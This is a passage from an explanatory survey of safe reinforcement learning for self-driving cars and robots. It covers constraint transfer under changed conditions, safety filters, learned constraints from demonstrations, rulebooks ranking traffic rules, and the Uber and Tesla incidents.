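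Suppose the car in the fast and slow example has learned to drive fast on half its drives, which puts it exactly at the limit of one close pass per drive on average. It then moves to a road with more cyclists, where a fast drive has four close passes. Without retraining, the car still drives fast half the time and averages two close passes, twice the limit. The engineers can keep the same threshold, but they have to retrain the policy, which will then drive fast on a quarter of its drives and average one close pass.

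Kwon and colleagues found the same effect on a small wheeled robot called Jackal. They trained policies in a simulator with a cost limit of 25, then ran them on the real robot without further training.

| Algorithm | Simulator | Real robot | Simulator, with examples | Real robot, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDAC | 26.3 | 112.5 | 23.2 | 58.1 |
| CPO | 17.8 | 36.2 | 12.9 | 12.6 |
| OffTRC | 18.0 | 16.5 | 14.5 | 17.3 |

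CPO was well within the limit in the simulator but well over it in reality. OffTRC stayed within it in both, probably because it applies the limit to the worst runs instead of the average, which leaves a larger margin. The examples helped the other two algorithms, though SDAC was still at more than twice the limit.

The walking robots had more success with frozen policies. Kim and colleagues recorded Raibo walking outdoors for about 25 minutes, and it stayed within its joint limits. One reason is that these teams varied the dynamics during training. Huang and colleagues varied the robot's load by up to half a kilogram and the floor's friction by a factor of 20. A policy trained this way can cope with conditions inside the range used in training, but the constraint gives no assurance outside that range.

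Lindner and colleagues searched for new actions in each scenario, and Kim and colleagues trained a new policy for each robot. Both results support reusing a constraint threshold when optimising again, but neither shows that a car already on the road will stay within its limit if conditions change.

A compromise is to keep adjusting the multiplier after training, while the car or robot is in use. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* does this in simulation and caps the multiplier at a value the researchers set separately for each environment. If a new scenario needed a multiplier above that cap, the car or robot could still break the limit.

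### Enforcing a limit while driving

Instead of retraining the policy, a system can check every action before the car carries it out. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) describes a safety layer that predicts the cost of each proposed action and, if the cost is too high, substitutes the closest action that meets the limit. For example, suppose the policy proposes accelerating at 1 metre per second squared, the predicted cost is 0.5 + 0.3a for an acceleration of a, and the limit is 0.65. The proposed action has a predicted cost of 0.8, so the layer reduces the acceleration to 0.5 metres per second squared. The layer learns its cost formula from data, so errors in the formula can make its corrections wrong.

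A control barrier function is a stricter version of the same idea. The designer defines a safety margin h, such as the distance to the car ahead minus the smallest acceptable distance, and allows only actions for which

h(next step) ≥ (1 − α) × h(now)

with α between 0 and 1. In an exercise from *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the margin is 0.5 and α is 0.2, so the margin after the next step must be at least 0.4. The margin can shrink a little at a time but cannot fall below zero. If training uses such a filter, the system should learn from the action the car actually performed, since it would otherwise credit the policy's original proposal with results that the filter produced.

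Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which the company Mobileye introduced in 2017, applies explicit rules of this kind to traffic. A following car must always be able to stop in time, even if the car in front brakes as hard as possible. The minimum gap is

vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

or zero if this is negative. Here v is the speed of the following car and u that of the car in front, ρ is the reaction time, a is the most the following car might accelerate before it reacts, b is the braking it can guarantee, and B is the hardest braking of the car in front. If both cars travel at 20 metres per second, with ρ = 0.5, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8, the gap must be about 40 metres. When the gap gets too small, the car has to brake whatever its policy proposes.

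Checks like these work for a frozen policy on a new road if a safe action is available and the model behind the check is right. If ice halves the braking of both cars, the same formula requires a gap of about 70 metres, but a car that still uses the dry-road figures will enforce only 40 metres at every step.

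## Constraints learned from people, and whether they transfer

A braking rule fails on ice if someone set its numbers for dry roads. Drivers also follow many limits that nobody has written down. Constraint inference is used to estimate these limits from demonstrations or human feedback. ACOL, the procedure from the driving-simulator experiment, uses people's answers to yes-or-no questions about whole drives. Most other methods use an expert's demonstrations and infer constraints from reward that the expert could have earned but gave up.

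### What an expert gives up

Suppose the reward counts only travel time, and a driver waits 30 seconds behind a cyclist instead of squeezing past. The reward can't explain the wait, so the driver was probably respecting some limit, and the pass they declined suggests what that limit is.

*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) uses an example with two bridges. In a simulator, an agent learns to cross the lower bridge because it is the shorter route to its goal. In the real world there is a lion on that bridge, so an expert takes the upper one. An agent that saw the expert's detour could conclude that it should avoid the lower bridge, even without knowing about the lion.

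This reasoning only works if the reward is known. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) explain that many combinations of reward and constraint could produce the same behaviour, so most methods take the reward as given and infer only the constraint. Anwar and colleagues consider this reasonable because the "do this" part of a task is often easy to write down. But any error in the assumed reward distorts the inferred constraint. If the reward leaves out comfort, for example, a driver who slows down for bends seems to give up reward for no reason, and the method may infer a constraint against fast cornering.

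### Alternating between a policy and a constraint

An early method comes from Scobee and Sastry's *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019). It assumes that the expert usually, but not always, picks routes with a high return. If C is the set of forbidden actions, the probability of a route τ that uses none of them is

P(τ | C) = exp(β · r(τ)) / Z(C)

Here r(τ) is the return of the route, β measures how reliably the expert picks good routes, and Z(C) is the sum of exp(β · r) over all routes that C permits. Routes that C forbids have probability zero. Forbidding a route the expert never took makes Z smaller, so the routes the expert took become more probable.

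Suppose the rewards are 3 for the lower bridge, 2 for the upper bridge and −3 for a long way round, and β is 1. If nothing is forbidden, the model gives the upper bridge a probability of 27%. Forbidding the lower bridge raises this to 99%, while forbidding the long way round leaves it at 27%, because the low reward already makes that route very unlikely. The method starts with an empty set of forbidden actions and repeatedly adds the one whose removal makes the demonstrations most probable, so it forbids the lower bridge first.

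Scobee and Sastry's method has to consider every state and action separately, and it needs to know the dynamics. Anwar and colleagues removed both requirements by training a neural network to rate each state and action between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (permitted). Their procedure works as follows:

1. Train a policy to maximise the known reward under the current constraint, adjusting a multiplier as in other constrained training.
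2. Let the policy act, and compare its behaviour with the expert's.
3. Lower the ratings of what the policy does but the expert doesn't, and raise the ratings of what the expert does.
4. Repeat until the policy behaves like the expert.

An extra term pushes all ratings towards 1, so that the network forbids as little as possible. The method is meant for hard constraints, but the ratings never quite reach 1, so a total cost limit of exactly zero would rule out every policy. The researchers therefore allowed a very small total cost during training. They report that the learned constraints also worked for simulated agents with different bodies or rewards.

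### Learning from several tasks

When demonstrations cover only one task, the simplest explanation of the expert's behaviour may be that everything the expert didn't do is forbidden. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), a different team from the one that trained Raibo, tried to prevent this in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* by using several tasks that share a constraint. A kitchen robot, for example, should not break plates whether it is making toast or washing up. Their method trains one policy per task, each with its own multiplier, then picks the constraint that penalises those policies most compared with the experts. An action that looks forbidden in one task may be allowed after all, because an expert uses it in another.

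The method was tested on a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The robot could walk through the walls but was not supposed to, and the method had to infer where the walls were from demonstrations of ten routes. It recovered the maze approximately when it used all ten together. When it used only one, it inferred nonexistent walls that would have blocked more than half of the routes. Learning ten separate constraints and combining them afterwards didn't work either.

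The robot had demonstrations for all ten routes on which the researchers tested it, so the maze experiment does not show how the constraint would work for a new goal. Kim and colleagues prove that identifying the constraint exactly requires as many distinct expert policies as there are combinations of state and action, and that every expert must give up some reward to obey the constraint. On a 7 × 7 grid with eight possible moves, that would take 392 policies. They also prove a more practical result, that a moderate number of tasks is enough to keep violations low on average if new tasks come from the same distribution as the old ones. Violations may still be more common for a passenger with an unusual destination.

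### Learning without knowing the goal

Recorded drives rarely come with a reward function, and drivers may have different goals, such as getting to work on time or enjoying the view. In *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024) therefore rely only on the demonstrations being safe. They describe each demonstrated policy by its feature totals and permit any policy whose totals are a weighted average of the demonstrated totals.

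For example, suppose one safe policy spends 6 seconds per drive above the speed limit and never gets too close to other cars, while another never speeds but spends 4 seconds too close. If the hidden rule limits a weighted sum of the two times, a policy with 3 seconds of speeding and 2 seconds too close must also be safe, because its sum is the average of two sums within the limit. A policy with 6 seconds of speeding and 4 seconds too close might break the rule, so the method excludes it. Lindner and colleagues prove that the policies the method allows form the largest set that can be guaranteed safe from such demonstrations without further assumptions.

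They tested the method at a simulated four-way intersection. In this experiment, Lindner's thesis reports, learned penalties caused substantially more violations after the goal changed. In that test, the demonstrations showed only left and right turns, and the car then had to drive straight on. In another test, the demonstrations took place among defensive drivers, and the car had to cope with aggressive ones. The learned constraints kept the car safe in both tests, and with about 200 demonstrations it also drove well. Cars with learned penalties usually avoided crashes, because crashes reduced their reward anyway, but ignored rules that conflicted with the reward, such as speed limits and keeping a distance.

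Sometimes the search found no policy that satisfied the learned constraints, so the car defaulted to standing still before the intersection. Kim and colleagues criticise the method for this kind of caution, because it permits only combinations of earlier behaviour and so may produce a policy that is far from optimal on a new task. This was a limited problem in the intersection tests, but a car with constraints learned only from motorway driving might be allowed to do hardly anything in a town.

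Lindner and colleagues also prove that a single learned penalty may fail to explain two experts who obey the same constraint. In the earlier example of fast and slow driving, an expert who earns 10 for driving fast and one who earns 16 would both choose the even mixture, but the penalty must be 3 to explain the first choice and 6 to explain the second. Kim and colleagues point out that this result does not apply to their method because it scales the constraint differently for each task.

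### Learning a correction to the reward

Within a single task, the separate multiplier may be unnecessary. The standard method has to search for a constraint, a multiplier and a policy, each of which depends on the other two. Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024) observe in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a cost of 1 with a multiplier of 3 has the same effect as a cost of 3 with a multiplier of 1. If the network can output costs of any size, it can learn the product directly, and the policy maximises r − c. This turns the problem into ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations, except that most of the reward is already known and only a correction has to be learned.

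Hugessen and colleagues compared the simple version with the standard method on five simulated robots, most of which had to stay out of a certain area. The simple version broke the constraint less often on nearly every measure. With three further changes to the training procedure, it also earned significantly more reward before the first violation. The researchers only had to tune one setting, the learning rate for the constraint. But results varied a lot between runs, and the two approaches used different algorithms to train the policy, so the researchers don't conclude that the simpler method is always better.

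*Lane-Following with Simple ICRL* applies it to Duckietown, a model town for robot cars. The known reward was for speed, and the demonstrations came from a program that steered along the middle of the lane. Cars trained on speed alone drove a long way but often left the lane. Cars trained on a hand-written reward stayed in the lane but hardly moved, apparently because the lane-keeping terms outweighed the reward for driving. The learned correction balanced lane-keeping and driving better. On the larger of two tracks, cars trained with it spent nearly twice as much time in the lane as those trained on speed alone, and still drove far.

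One of the trained policies also drove a real robot a few times around a copy of the smaller track. This is encouraging because the researcher had made no special preparations for the move from simulation to reality, but the goal and the road layout had not changed.

### Two paths and a penalty of 1.5

Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, agree that the correction is easier to learn. For a given accuracy, their upper bound on the number of samples is lower for the correction than for the constraint by a factor of about 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.9 the factor is 100. This is a ratio of two upper bounds, so the real difference may be smaller. The constraint takes more samples because an action the expert declined is evidence of a constraint only if it would have earned more reward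 than the expert's choice, and the method has to estimate whether it would have.

Their objection concerns what happens when the scenario changes. Suppose an unsafe path earns a reward of 10 and a safe path earns 9, and the expert takes the safe one. To reproduce this choice, the correction must subtract more than 1 from the unsafe path's reward. The penalty is therefore 1 + η, where η is the extra margin, or 1.5 if η = 0.5. Now suppose roadworks reduce the safe path's reward to 8.

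| Scenario | Method | Unsafe path | Safe path | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Reward alone | 10 | 9 | Unsafe |
| Original | Learned penalty | 8.5 | 9 | Safe |
| Original | Learned constraint | Forbidden | 9 | Safe |
| Roadworks | Learned penalty | 8.5 | 8 | Unsafe |
| Roadworks | Learned constraint | Forbidden | 8 | Safe |

The penalty fails when the safe path loses more than η compared with the unsafe one. The demonstrations don't determine η, because every penalty above 1 explains the expert's choice equally well.

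Yue and colleagues prove a general version of each half of this example. Their lemma shows that, for hard constraints, if an action breaks the constraint and would earn more than the expert's choice in both the old and new environments, an accurately learned constraint prevents that action in the new environment, however large its reward. The action's learned cost only has to be above zero.

Their theorem gives conditions under which the correction fails. In the old environment, the corrected reward makes the forbidden action worth less than the expert's action by some margin (0.5 in the example). The agent takes the forbidden action if the new rewards and dynamics improve it relative to the expert's action by more than this margin (by 1 in the example), and it is also worth more than every other action.

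Changes in reward and dynamics can also combine. In Yue and colleagues' small grid example, with a penalty of 3, the step towards an unsafe cell is worth 1.9 and the safe step is worth 2.4. When they double the reward at the goal from 10 to 20 and make movement less reliable in a few cells, the unsafe step is worth 6.8 and the safe one 4.0.

### Tests in new environments

They tested both approaches in four larger grid worlds, where an agent had to reach a goal without entering forbidden cells. In the original environments, the agent moved at random 5% of the time and the goal was worth 1. In the four new environments, it moved at random 10% of the time and the goal was worth 2, 7, 7 and 15. The correction was quicker to learn than the constraint, and both approaches were safe in the original environments. In all four new environments, agents with the learned correction entered forbidden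 cells, while agents with the learned constraint avoided them and earned about as much as the expert.

Some of these changes are extreme, and all of them make the goal more valuable, which is when a fixed penalty becomes dangerous. A test on a simulated two-legged robot used a smaller change, with rewards 10% higher and some sensor noise. The correction again failed to keep the robot out of the forbidden area, and the constraint again transferred better. Yue and colleagues ran each of these tests with only three random seeds.

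Hugessen and colleagues had already offered an answer to this objection. The correction their method learns is the same as a learned constraint apart from its scale, so a designer can learn it with their simpler method and then use it as a constraint, with a new multiplier for each new task. In the two-path example, the designer would treat the 1.5 as a cost and set a limit on it, which would rule out the unsafe path whatever the safe one earned. Yue and colleagues' experiments do not test this option, because their agents keep adding the old correction to the new reward.

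The answer seems right for the two-path example but may be harder to apply elsewhere. A correction can reproduce the expert's choices even if it also subtracts a little from harmless actions. Such a small penalty hardly matters, but a hard limit of zero would forbid those actions. Hugessen and colleagues push the learned cost towards zero only on what the expert did. Their five robot tasks did not include a change of environment, so we don't yet know how well the converted constraint would work in a new one.

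### What the demonstrations leave open

Both approaches assume that the expert obeys a limit. If the expert was instead making a trade-off, the penalty may be right and the constraint wrong, and the original demonstration is not enough to tell which. If the expert still takes the safe path when it earns 8, the penalty must be above 2, and if the expert still takes it when it earns 1, the penalty must be above 9. Demonstrations on many different roads would therefore help, since they would reveal a trade-off if there was one and raise the inferred penalty if there wasn't.

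The lemma also applies only if the constraint makes a difference in the original environment. If every cyclist in the recorded drives was on a wide road, drivers lost no time by leaving enough space, so the drives contain no evidence of a rule against close passes. The learned constraint may therefore permit close passes on a narrow road.

For soft constraints, the guarantee mostly disappears because the size of the learned cost matters again. Yue and colleagues give an example, simplified here by leaving out discounting. Entering a certain cell has a true cost of 1, and the limit is 0.8. The expert avoids the cell, and a learned cost of 0.85 explains this just as well as the true one. In the new environment, an agent that tries to enter the cell succeeds only 90% of the time. The true expected cost of trying is 0.9, which is above the limit, but the agent calculates 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.765 and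 tries to enter.

Learned soft constraints still have one advantage in that their costs do not depend on the reward. In one grid world with a soft limit, Yue and colleagues raised the value of the goal in steps from 1 to 2 without changing the dynamics. The correction was safe up to 1.4 and unsafe from 1.6 onwards, while the learned constraint stayed safe at every value.

Even with a hard constraint and plenty of data, several rules may explain the same behaviour. A driver who stays behind a cyclist could be following a rule against close passes, against crossing the centre line, or against overtaking on that road. Kim and colleagues note that if two constraints differ only in situations the expert never visits, there is no clear way to choose between them. A recording of the driver crossing the centre line to get round a parked van would rule out the second rule, but not the third if the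 van was on another street. The choice matters on a new road, because a car that learned never to cross the centre line would get stuck behind a parked van.

Many real limits also depend on circumstances. Liu and colleagues give the example of merging onto a motorway, where drivers accept a smaller gap in slow, dense traffic and good weather than at high speed in the rain. A method given only the gap, and not the weather or the speed, would learn from fair-weather drives that small gaps are always acceptable.

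In most of these experiments, the "experts" were programs designed to obey the true constraint. Real drivers are sometimes distracted, or wait behind a cyclist because they are in no hurry. Hugessen and colleagues tested recordings in which 20%, 50% or 80% of the runs broke the constraint, and both their method and the standard one still learned policies with almost no violations. Kim and colleagues added random noise to their experts' actions. Their method no longer recovered the exact constraint, but the resulting policy was as safe as the expert and got more reward. But people's mistakes are less random than this. If most drivers on a road slightly exceed the speed limit, a method that learns from them will probably learn a limit that is slightly too high.

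### A constraint that belongs to one vehicle

A driver who wants to avoid hitting a tree also avoids every situation in which hitting it has become inevitable. In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) argue that constraint inference learns to forbid all these situations, not just the collision. In control engineering, the collision states are called the failure set, and the backward reachable tube is the larger set of states from which failure is inevitable.

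The distance at which a crash becomes unavoidable depends on the vehicle. A vehicle travelling at v metres per second that can brake at b metres per second squared needs v²/(2b) metres to stop. At 20 metres per second, a sports car with b = 8 needs 25 metres and a loaded van with b = 4 needs 50. If there is no room to swerve, the sports car can still stop when it is 40 metres from a tree at that speed, but the van will hit it.

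An expert who avoids the failure set also never enters the tube, because every path from the tube leads to failure. The best policy is therefore the same whether the rule forbids only the failure set or the whole tube, so demonstrations can't show which rule the expert followed. The learning method compares the expert with an unconstrained policy that occasionally visits every state. If the expert also does so for every state outside the tube, the states that only the unconstrained policy visits are exactly the tube. The proof assumes that training works perfectly.

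Qadri and colleagues checked this with a simulated car that had to drive around a circular obstacle. One version could steer and change speed about twice as strongly as the other. They trained a constraint for each version from about 200 demonstrations and compared it with the tube that a standard numerical method calculates. The constraint and the tube roughly matched for both versions. The learned constraint was clearly larger than the obstacle for the less agile car but nearly the same as the obstacle for the agile one, which may be why earlier studies with agile simulated robots did not notice the difference.

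If engineers apply the van's constraint to the sports car, the sports car becomes too cautious, which hurts its usefulness more than its safety. At 20 metres per second, it has to stay 50 metres from the tree, although 25 metres would be enough. If it starts inside the forbidden area, no policy can satisfy the constraint.

Moving a constraint from a very agile car to a less agile one causes no such loss, according to Qadri and colleagues, because the agile car's constraint is practically the failure set. They expect a moderately agile car's constraint to make a less agile car too cautious, which looks too pessimistic. A van that starts braking 50 metres from the tree stays outside the sports car's forbidden area until it stops, so the sports car's constraint does not make it brake earlier than it has to.

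The van's planner must still account for the van's own braking ability, though. If engineers use the sports car's constraint only to check the current state, the check will pass at 30 metres, when the van can no longer stop in time. The learned constraint then has the same weakness as the safe-distance formula with dry-road figures.

Two changes might make learned constraints less dependent on the vehicle. Engineers could learn them from features that do not involve the dynamics, as Chirra and colleagues did when they hid the robot's speed and acceleration from the learned cost. Or they could collect demonstrations from several vehicles, learn a constraint for each, and forbid only the states that every constraint forbids, as Qadri and colleagues suggest for future work. Combining the van and the sports car this way would remove the van's extra 25 metres, but the forbidden region would still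 include the sports car's stopping distance. The region would shrink to nearly the tree itself only if some vehicle in the data could stop almost instantly.

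## Rules that conflict or do not fit: surveys and accident reports

Suppose a lorry has broken down on a two-lane road with a solid centre line. The car behind it has a hard constraint against crossing the line, which an engineer wrote or the car learned from careful drivers, so it waits until somebody tows the lorry away. Most drivers would check for oncoming traffic and go round. *DriveJudge* (2026), which collects annotated driving examples, labels it reasonable for a car to edge across a double yellow line because of a stopped truck, but unreasonable to stay in the opposite lane for too long.

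### When no action satisfies every rule

The waiting car satisfies its constraint but is useless to its passenger. If the designer also requires the car to arrive within an hour, no policy satisfies both constraints, so the problem is infeasible. Emergencies can also make the problem infeasible. Suppose part of the lorry's load falls onto the road 15 metres ahead of a car that needs 25 metres to stop, and another vehicle is coming the other way. Every option breaks a rule against collisions, and the constraints do not specify which collision is less bad. A weighted sum avoids this problem because it ranks every pair of options, even when both are terrible.

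A robot in a crowd can also get stuck even though a feasible path typically exists, as Trautman (2013) points out in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*. Trautman and Krause (2010) described this "freezing robot" problem in *Unfreezing the robot*. Once a crowd is complex enough, the robot's planner rates every path forward as unsafe, so the robot stops or makes unnecessary manoeuvres.

An example with invented numbers shows how this happens. Four people walk towards a robot in a corridor 6 metres wide. Each is half a metre wide, and the planner adds a quarter of a metre of uncertainty on each side for every second it looks ahead. Two seconds ahead, each person could be anywhere in a band 1.5 metres wide, and four such bands can fill the corridor. If the robot may not enter any space where somebody might be, it has no way through.

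*Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) explains that a robot can freeze even with exact predictions of everyone's path, unless it also has a model of how people cooperate. If the four people are evenly spaced, the gaps between them are 0.8 metres wide. A robot that needs a metre does not fit, but it would if two people each moved 10 centimetres aside, as people in a corridor normally do.

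Trautman and Krause's solution was to predict everyone's movements together. Their method uses Gaussian processes, here meaning probability distributions over the whole path someone might take. The "interacting" version also includes the robot's path, so the predictions allow for people making room for it. In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested an extended version in 488 runs among real crowds, and later concluded that a model of cooperation is critical for safe and efficient navigation in such crowds.

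This approach keeps the rule against collisions and changes only the predictions. It depends on people stepping aside, so a robot that expects too much cooperation could become dangerous. It also cannot help the car behind the lorry, because the lorry will not move.

### Ranking the rules

In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company, assume that a car will sometimes have to break a rule and that designers should decide in advance which one. A rulebook is a set of rules with an order of priority. Each rule gives every possible course of events a violation score, which is zero if the car obeys the rule and higher the worse the violation. The car chooses the least bad option available, so it can still make a choice when every option breaks a rule.

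If every rule has its own place in the order, the car compares two trajectories as follows:

1. It compares their scores on the highest-priority rule.
2. If one trajectory has a lower score, the car chooses it, whatever the scores on the other rules.
3. If the scores are equal, the car moves on to the next rule.

This is called lexicographic comparison because dictionaries order words the same way, letter by letter. The table shows this comparison for the lorry, with three rules and two trajectories.

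| Priority | Rule | Waiting | Passing the lorry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Don't collide | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Don't stay blocked by an obstacle | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | Don't cross the solid line (seconds across it) | 0 | 4 |

The two trajectories tie on the first rule, and passing has the lower score on the second, so the car passes. If passing would cause a collision with an oncoming vehicle, it scores worse on the first rule, so the car waits. But if the designer swaps the second and third rules, the car waits forever, just as it did under the hard constraint. A ranking therefore always gives the car a best option, but that option may not be sensible.

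The designer did not have to choose a weight for crossing the line, but the car would pass even if it had to spend 40 seconds on the wrong side instead of 4. The second rule also needs a careful definition of "blocked", or the car will overtake a queue at a red light. If the first rule scores the probability of a collision, the car will never pass unless the designer chooses a threshold below which a risk counts as zero.

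Censi and colleagues do not require a complete order of the rules. One trajectory counts as at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on some rule of higher priority. Some pairs of trajectories cannot be ranked this way, which leaves the choice to the developer. Designers can also combine rules of equal rank into a weighted sum, but they can then still face the problem of choosing weights. In one planning experiment, changing the weight on turning changed the path the car took near an intersection.

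How a rule scores violations matters most when a violation is unavoidable. A rule that scores 1 for any collision and 0 otherwise gives the car no reason to brake once it is certain to hit someone. Censi and colleagues suggest scoring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that the car slows down as much as it can.

Planning experiments by Censi and colleagues show how much the order of rules can matter. Two vehicles suddenly appear 12 metres ahead of a car travelling at 9.5 metres per second, too close for it to stop with the braking allowed. If all collisions count equally, the car swerves into the opposite lane and hits the vehicle there, because this gives it more distance to slow down. If avoiding collisions that are the car's fault takes priority over avoiding those that others cause, it stays in its lane and hits the vehicle coming the wrong way, which avoids fault but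 makes the collision faster. The researchers argue that regulators should settle such priorities after public debate, rather than leave them to engineers.

nuTonomy's own rulebooks had about 15 rules in 2019. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including rare ones such as not scaring farm animals.

### Do people judge driving by ranked rules?

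In *The Reasonable Crowd*, Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021) compared a rulebook with people's judgements. They simulated 92 traffic scenarios and showed 65 experienced drivers pairs of videos in which a car handled the same scenario in two ways. The drivers chose the more reasonable behaviour, giving 40,560 answers about 1,682 pairs. The rulebook ranked 14 rules, and experts had written it without seeing these data.

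The rulebook matched the crowd's overall preference on 78.9% of the pairs it could compare. It left 118 pairs undecided, often because one car passed too close to a vehicle on its left and the other too close to one on its right. The median annotator agreed with the crowd's preference 84.1% of the time, so the rulebook came fairly close to a typical annotator.

However, logistic regression, which adds up the rules' violation scores using a fixed weight for each rule, did about as well as the rulebook. It matched the crowd on 79.1% of pairs, compared with 78.4% for the rulebook when a small decision tree settled the undecided pairs. Unlike the rulebook, the regression had to be fitted to data, but Helou and colleagues tested it on scenarios left out of the fitting. Overall accuracy therefore gives little reason to think that people rank rules rather than trade them off.

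In one pair, the car hit either a pedestrian or another vehicle, and 29 of 34 annotators preferred the collision with the vehicle. The rulebook also ranked that collision as better, but the fitted weights ranked hitting the pedestrian as better. In another pair, the car either passed much too close to a vehicle on its right or strayed slightly onto the wrong side of the road. All 14 annotators preferred the slight straying, but the rulebook ranked the near miss as better because it gave higher priority to staying on the correct side of the road. People seem to want a pedestrian's life to take strict priority, but small breaches of lane and clearance rules to be traded off against each other, much like the division between limits and trade-offs described at the start.

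The judgements came from videos of simulated driving in sunny weather, without bicycles, traffic lights or stop signs. Other road users did not react to the car, and the videos did not always show clearly whether a collision had happened. Helou and colleagues also note that speed and comfort are hard to judge in a simulation. The results are therefore better evidence about lane position and clearance than about how passengers would feel.

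Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026), in *ScenicRules*, tested a new rulebook on the same judgements. They grouped the rules, for example into safety-critical rules and rules about the correct use of the road, so that a designer can reorder a few groups instead of many separate rules. The rulebook matched the crowd on 80.9% of pairs. When they chose the best order for each scenario, the match rose to about 86%. They appear to have chosen and scored these orders on the same judgements, so some of the gain may not carry over to new ones.

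In one scenario, several pedestrians walked up close to the car. The standard rule order favoured swerving to restore the clearance, but most annotators wanted the car to hold its course because the pedestrians had caused the problem. Chang and colleagues also describe cases where they would change the order. An ambulance on duty may rank progress above driving on the correct side, a car in dense traffic should give more priority to making its intentions clear, and a car with weak brakes should give more priority to keeping its distance. The goal, surroundings and dynamics change in these cases, so a fixed ranking can fail for the same reasons as a fixed weight.

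The exact definition of a rule matters too. When Chang and colleagues checked whether the centre of the car, rather than the whole car, was on the correct side of the road, the rulebook's preference changed for 69 pairs.

### Personal preferences within strict rules

If passengers want trade-offs on some matters and firm limits on others, a car could learn the trade-offs and leave the limits alone. Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles*, do this by scoring each drive on how comfortably it satisfies the traffic rules. For two requirements that must both hold, the score is

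score = min(w₁m₁, w₂m₂)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the margins by which the drive meets each requirement, and w₁ and w₂ are positive weights learned from one passenger's choices. A negative margin means the drive breaks that requirement.

Suppose drive A has margins of 2 and 1 on two rules, drive B has margins of 1 and 3, and each drive's score is its smaller weighted margin. With weights of 0.5 and 1, A scores 1 and B scores 0.5, so A ranks higher. Swapping the weights reverses the ranking, with A scoring 0.5 and B scoring 1. The passenger's choices determine which weights fit. A drive with a margin of −0.1 on either rule always gets a negative score, because multiplying by a positive weight cannot change the sign, so no set of weights can rank it above a drive that obeys both rules.

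Eight people each chose one drive from each of 50 pairs of simulated drives toward a stop sign and 50 pairs toward a pedestrian crossing. All the drives obeyed the rules. Scores learned from these choices predicted 77.0% of new choices at the stop sign and 91.4% at the crossing, about as well as or slightly better than two standard methods.

The researchers then tested one participant's stop-sign scores on 100 pairs in which one drive broke the rule. Their method always ranked the lawful drive higher, as its design guarantees. The standard methods, trained only on lawful drives, did so in 40% and 31% of pairs. After training on 50 pairs that included violations, they did so in 87% and 100%. Examples of bad driving can therefore teach these methods the rule too, but don't guarantee that they will follow it in new cases.

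The study has not yet used the learned scores to control a car. In the stop-sign test, the rule is worded so that every drive that fails to stop scores minus infinity, whether the car rolls through at walking pace or drives through at full speed. If an emergency forced the car to break this rule, the score would not help it choose how to break it.

### Four cases on public roads

Companies mostly keep their cars' internal objectives private, so none of the following cases proves that a reward weight was the cause, but official documents describe some of the design decisions in detail.

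In March 2018, one of Uber's automated test vehicles killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reports that the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. The system kept switching its classification between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and discarded the record of her earlier movement each time, so it could not predict that she would walk into the vehicle's path.

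The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to delay emergency braking for one second, because the company worried that false alarms could cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. The human operator was expected to intervene, but no alert sounded when the pause began, and she had been looking down until about a second before impact. When the pause ended, the system could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits. It was designed in that case to sound an alert and slow the car gradually, rather than brake as hard as those limits allowed. The car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h).

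This looks like a badly set trade-off. Reducing false alarms is useful, and a one-second pause may be tolerable if the operator is watching the road, but it is far more dangerous if she isn't. The system was also designed not to brake hard once a collision was inevitable, although a slower impact is less harmful. By a rough calculation, braking at the system's limit of 7 metres per second squared over the last 22 metres would have reduced the impact speed to about 30 km/h. This assumes full braking from the first moment, but a separate limit on how quickly braking could increase would have prevented that.

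The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors. It also found that the restriction on emergency braking had increased the risk. Uber later changed the system to brake as hard as its limits allowed, even when braking could only make a collision less severe.

Tesla's rolling stops were a deliberate trade-off. According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), software released in October 2020 let some cars pass through junctions with stop signs on every approach at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h) without stopping. They could do this only if the driver had enabled the feature, every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less, the car had good visibility, and it detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Otherwise, the car came to a complete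 stop.

After two meetings with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, Tesla recalled 53,822 vehicles and disabled the feature. It knew of no crashes or injuries that the feature had caused. The law requires a full stop, and Tesla had replaced that limit with a trade-off, although one could argue that the conditions made a rolling stop nearly harmless. Most of the stop-sign violations in the Tartu study were rolling stops of this kind. Tesla's engineers had written the conditions explicitly, so the behavior did not come from a policy exploiting a loophole in its reward.

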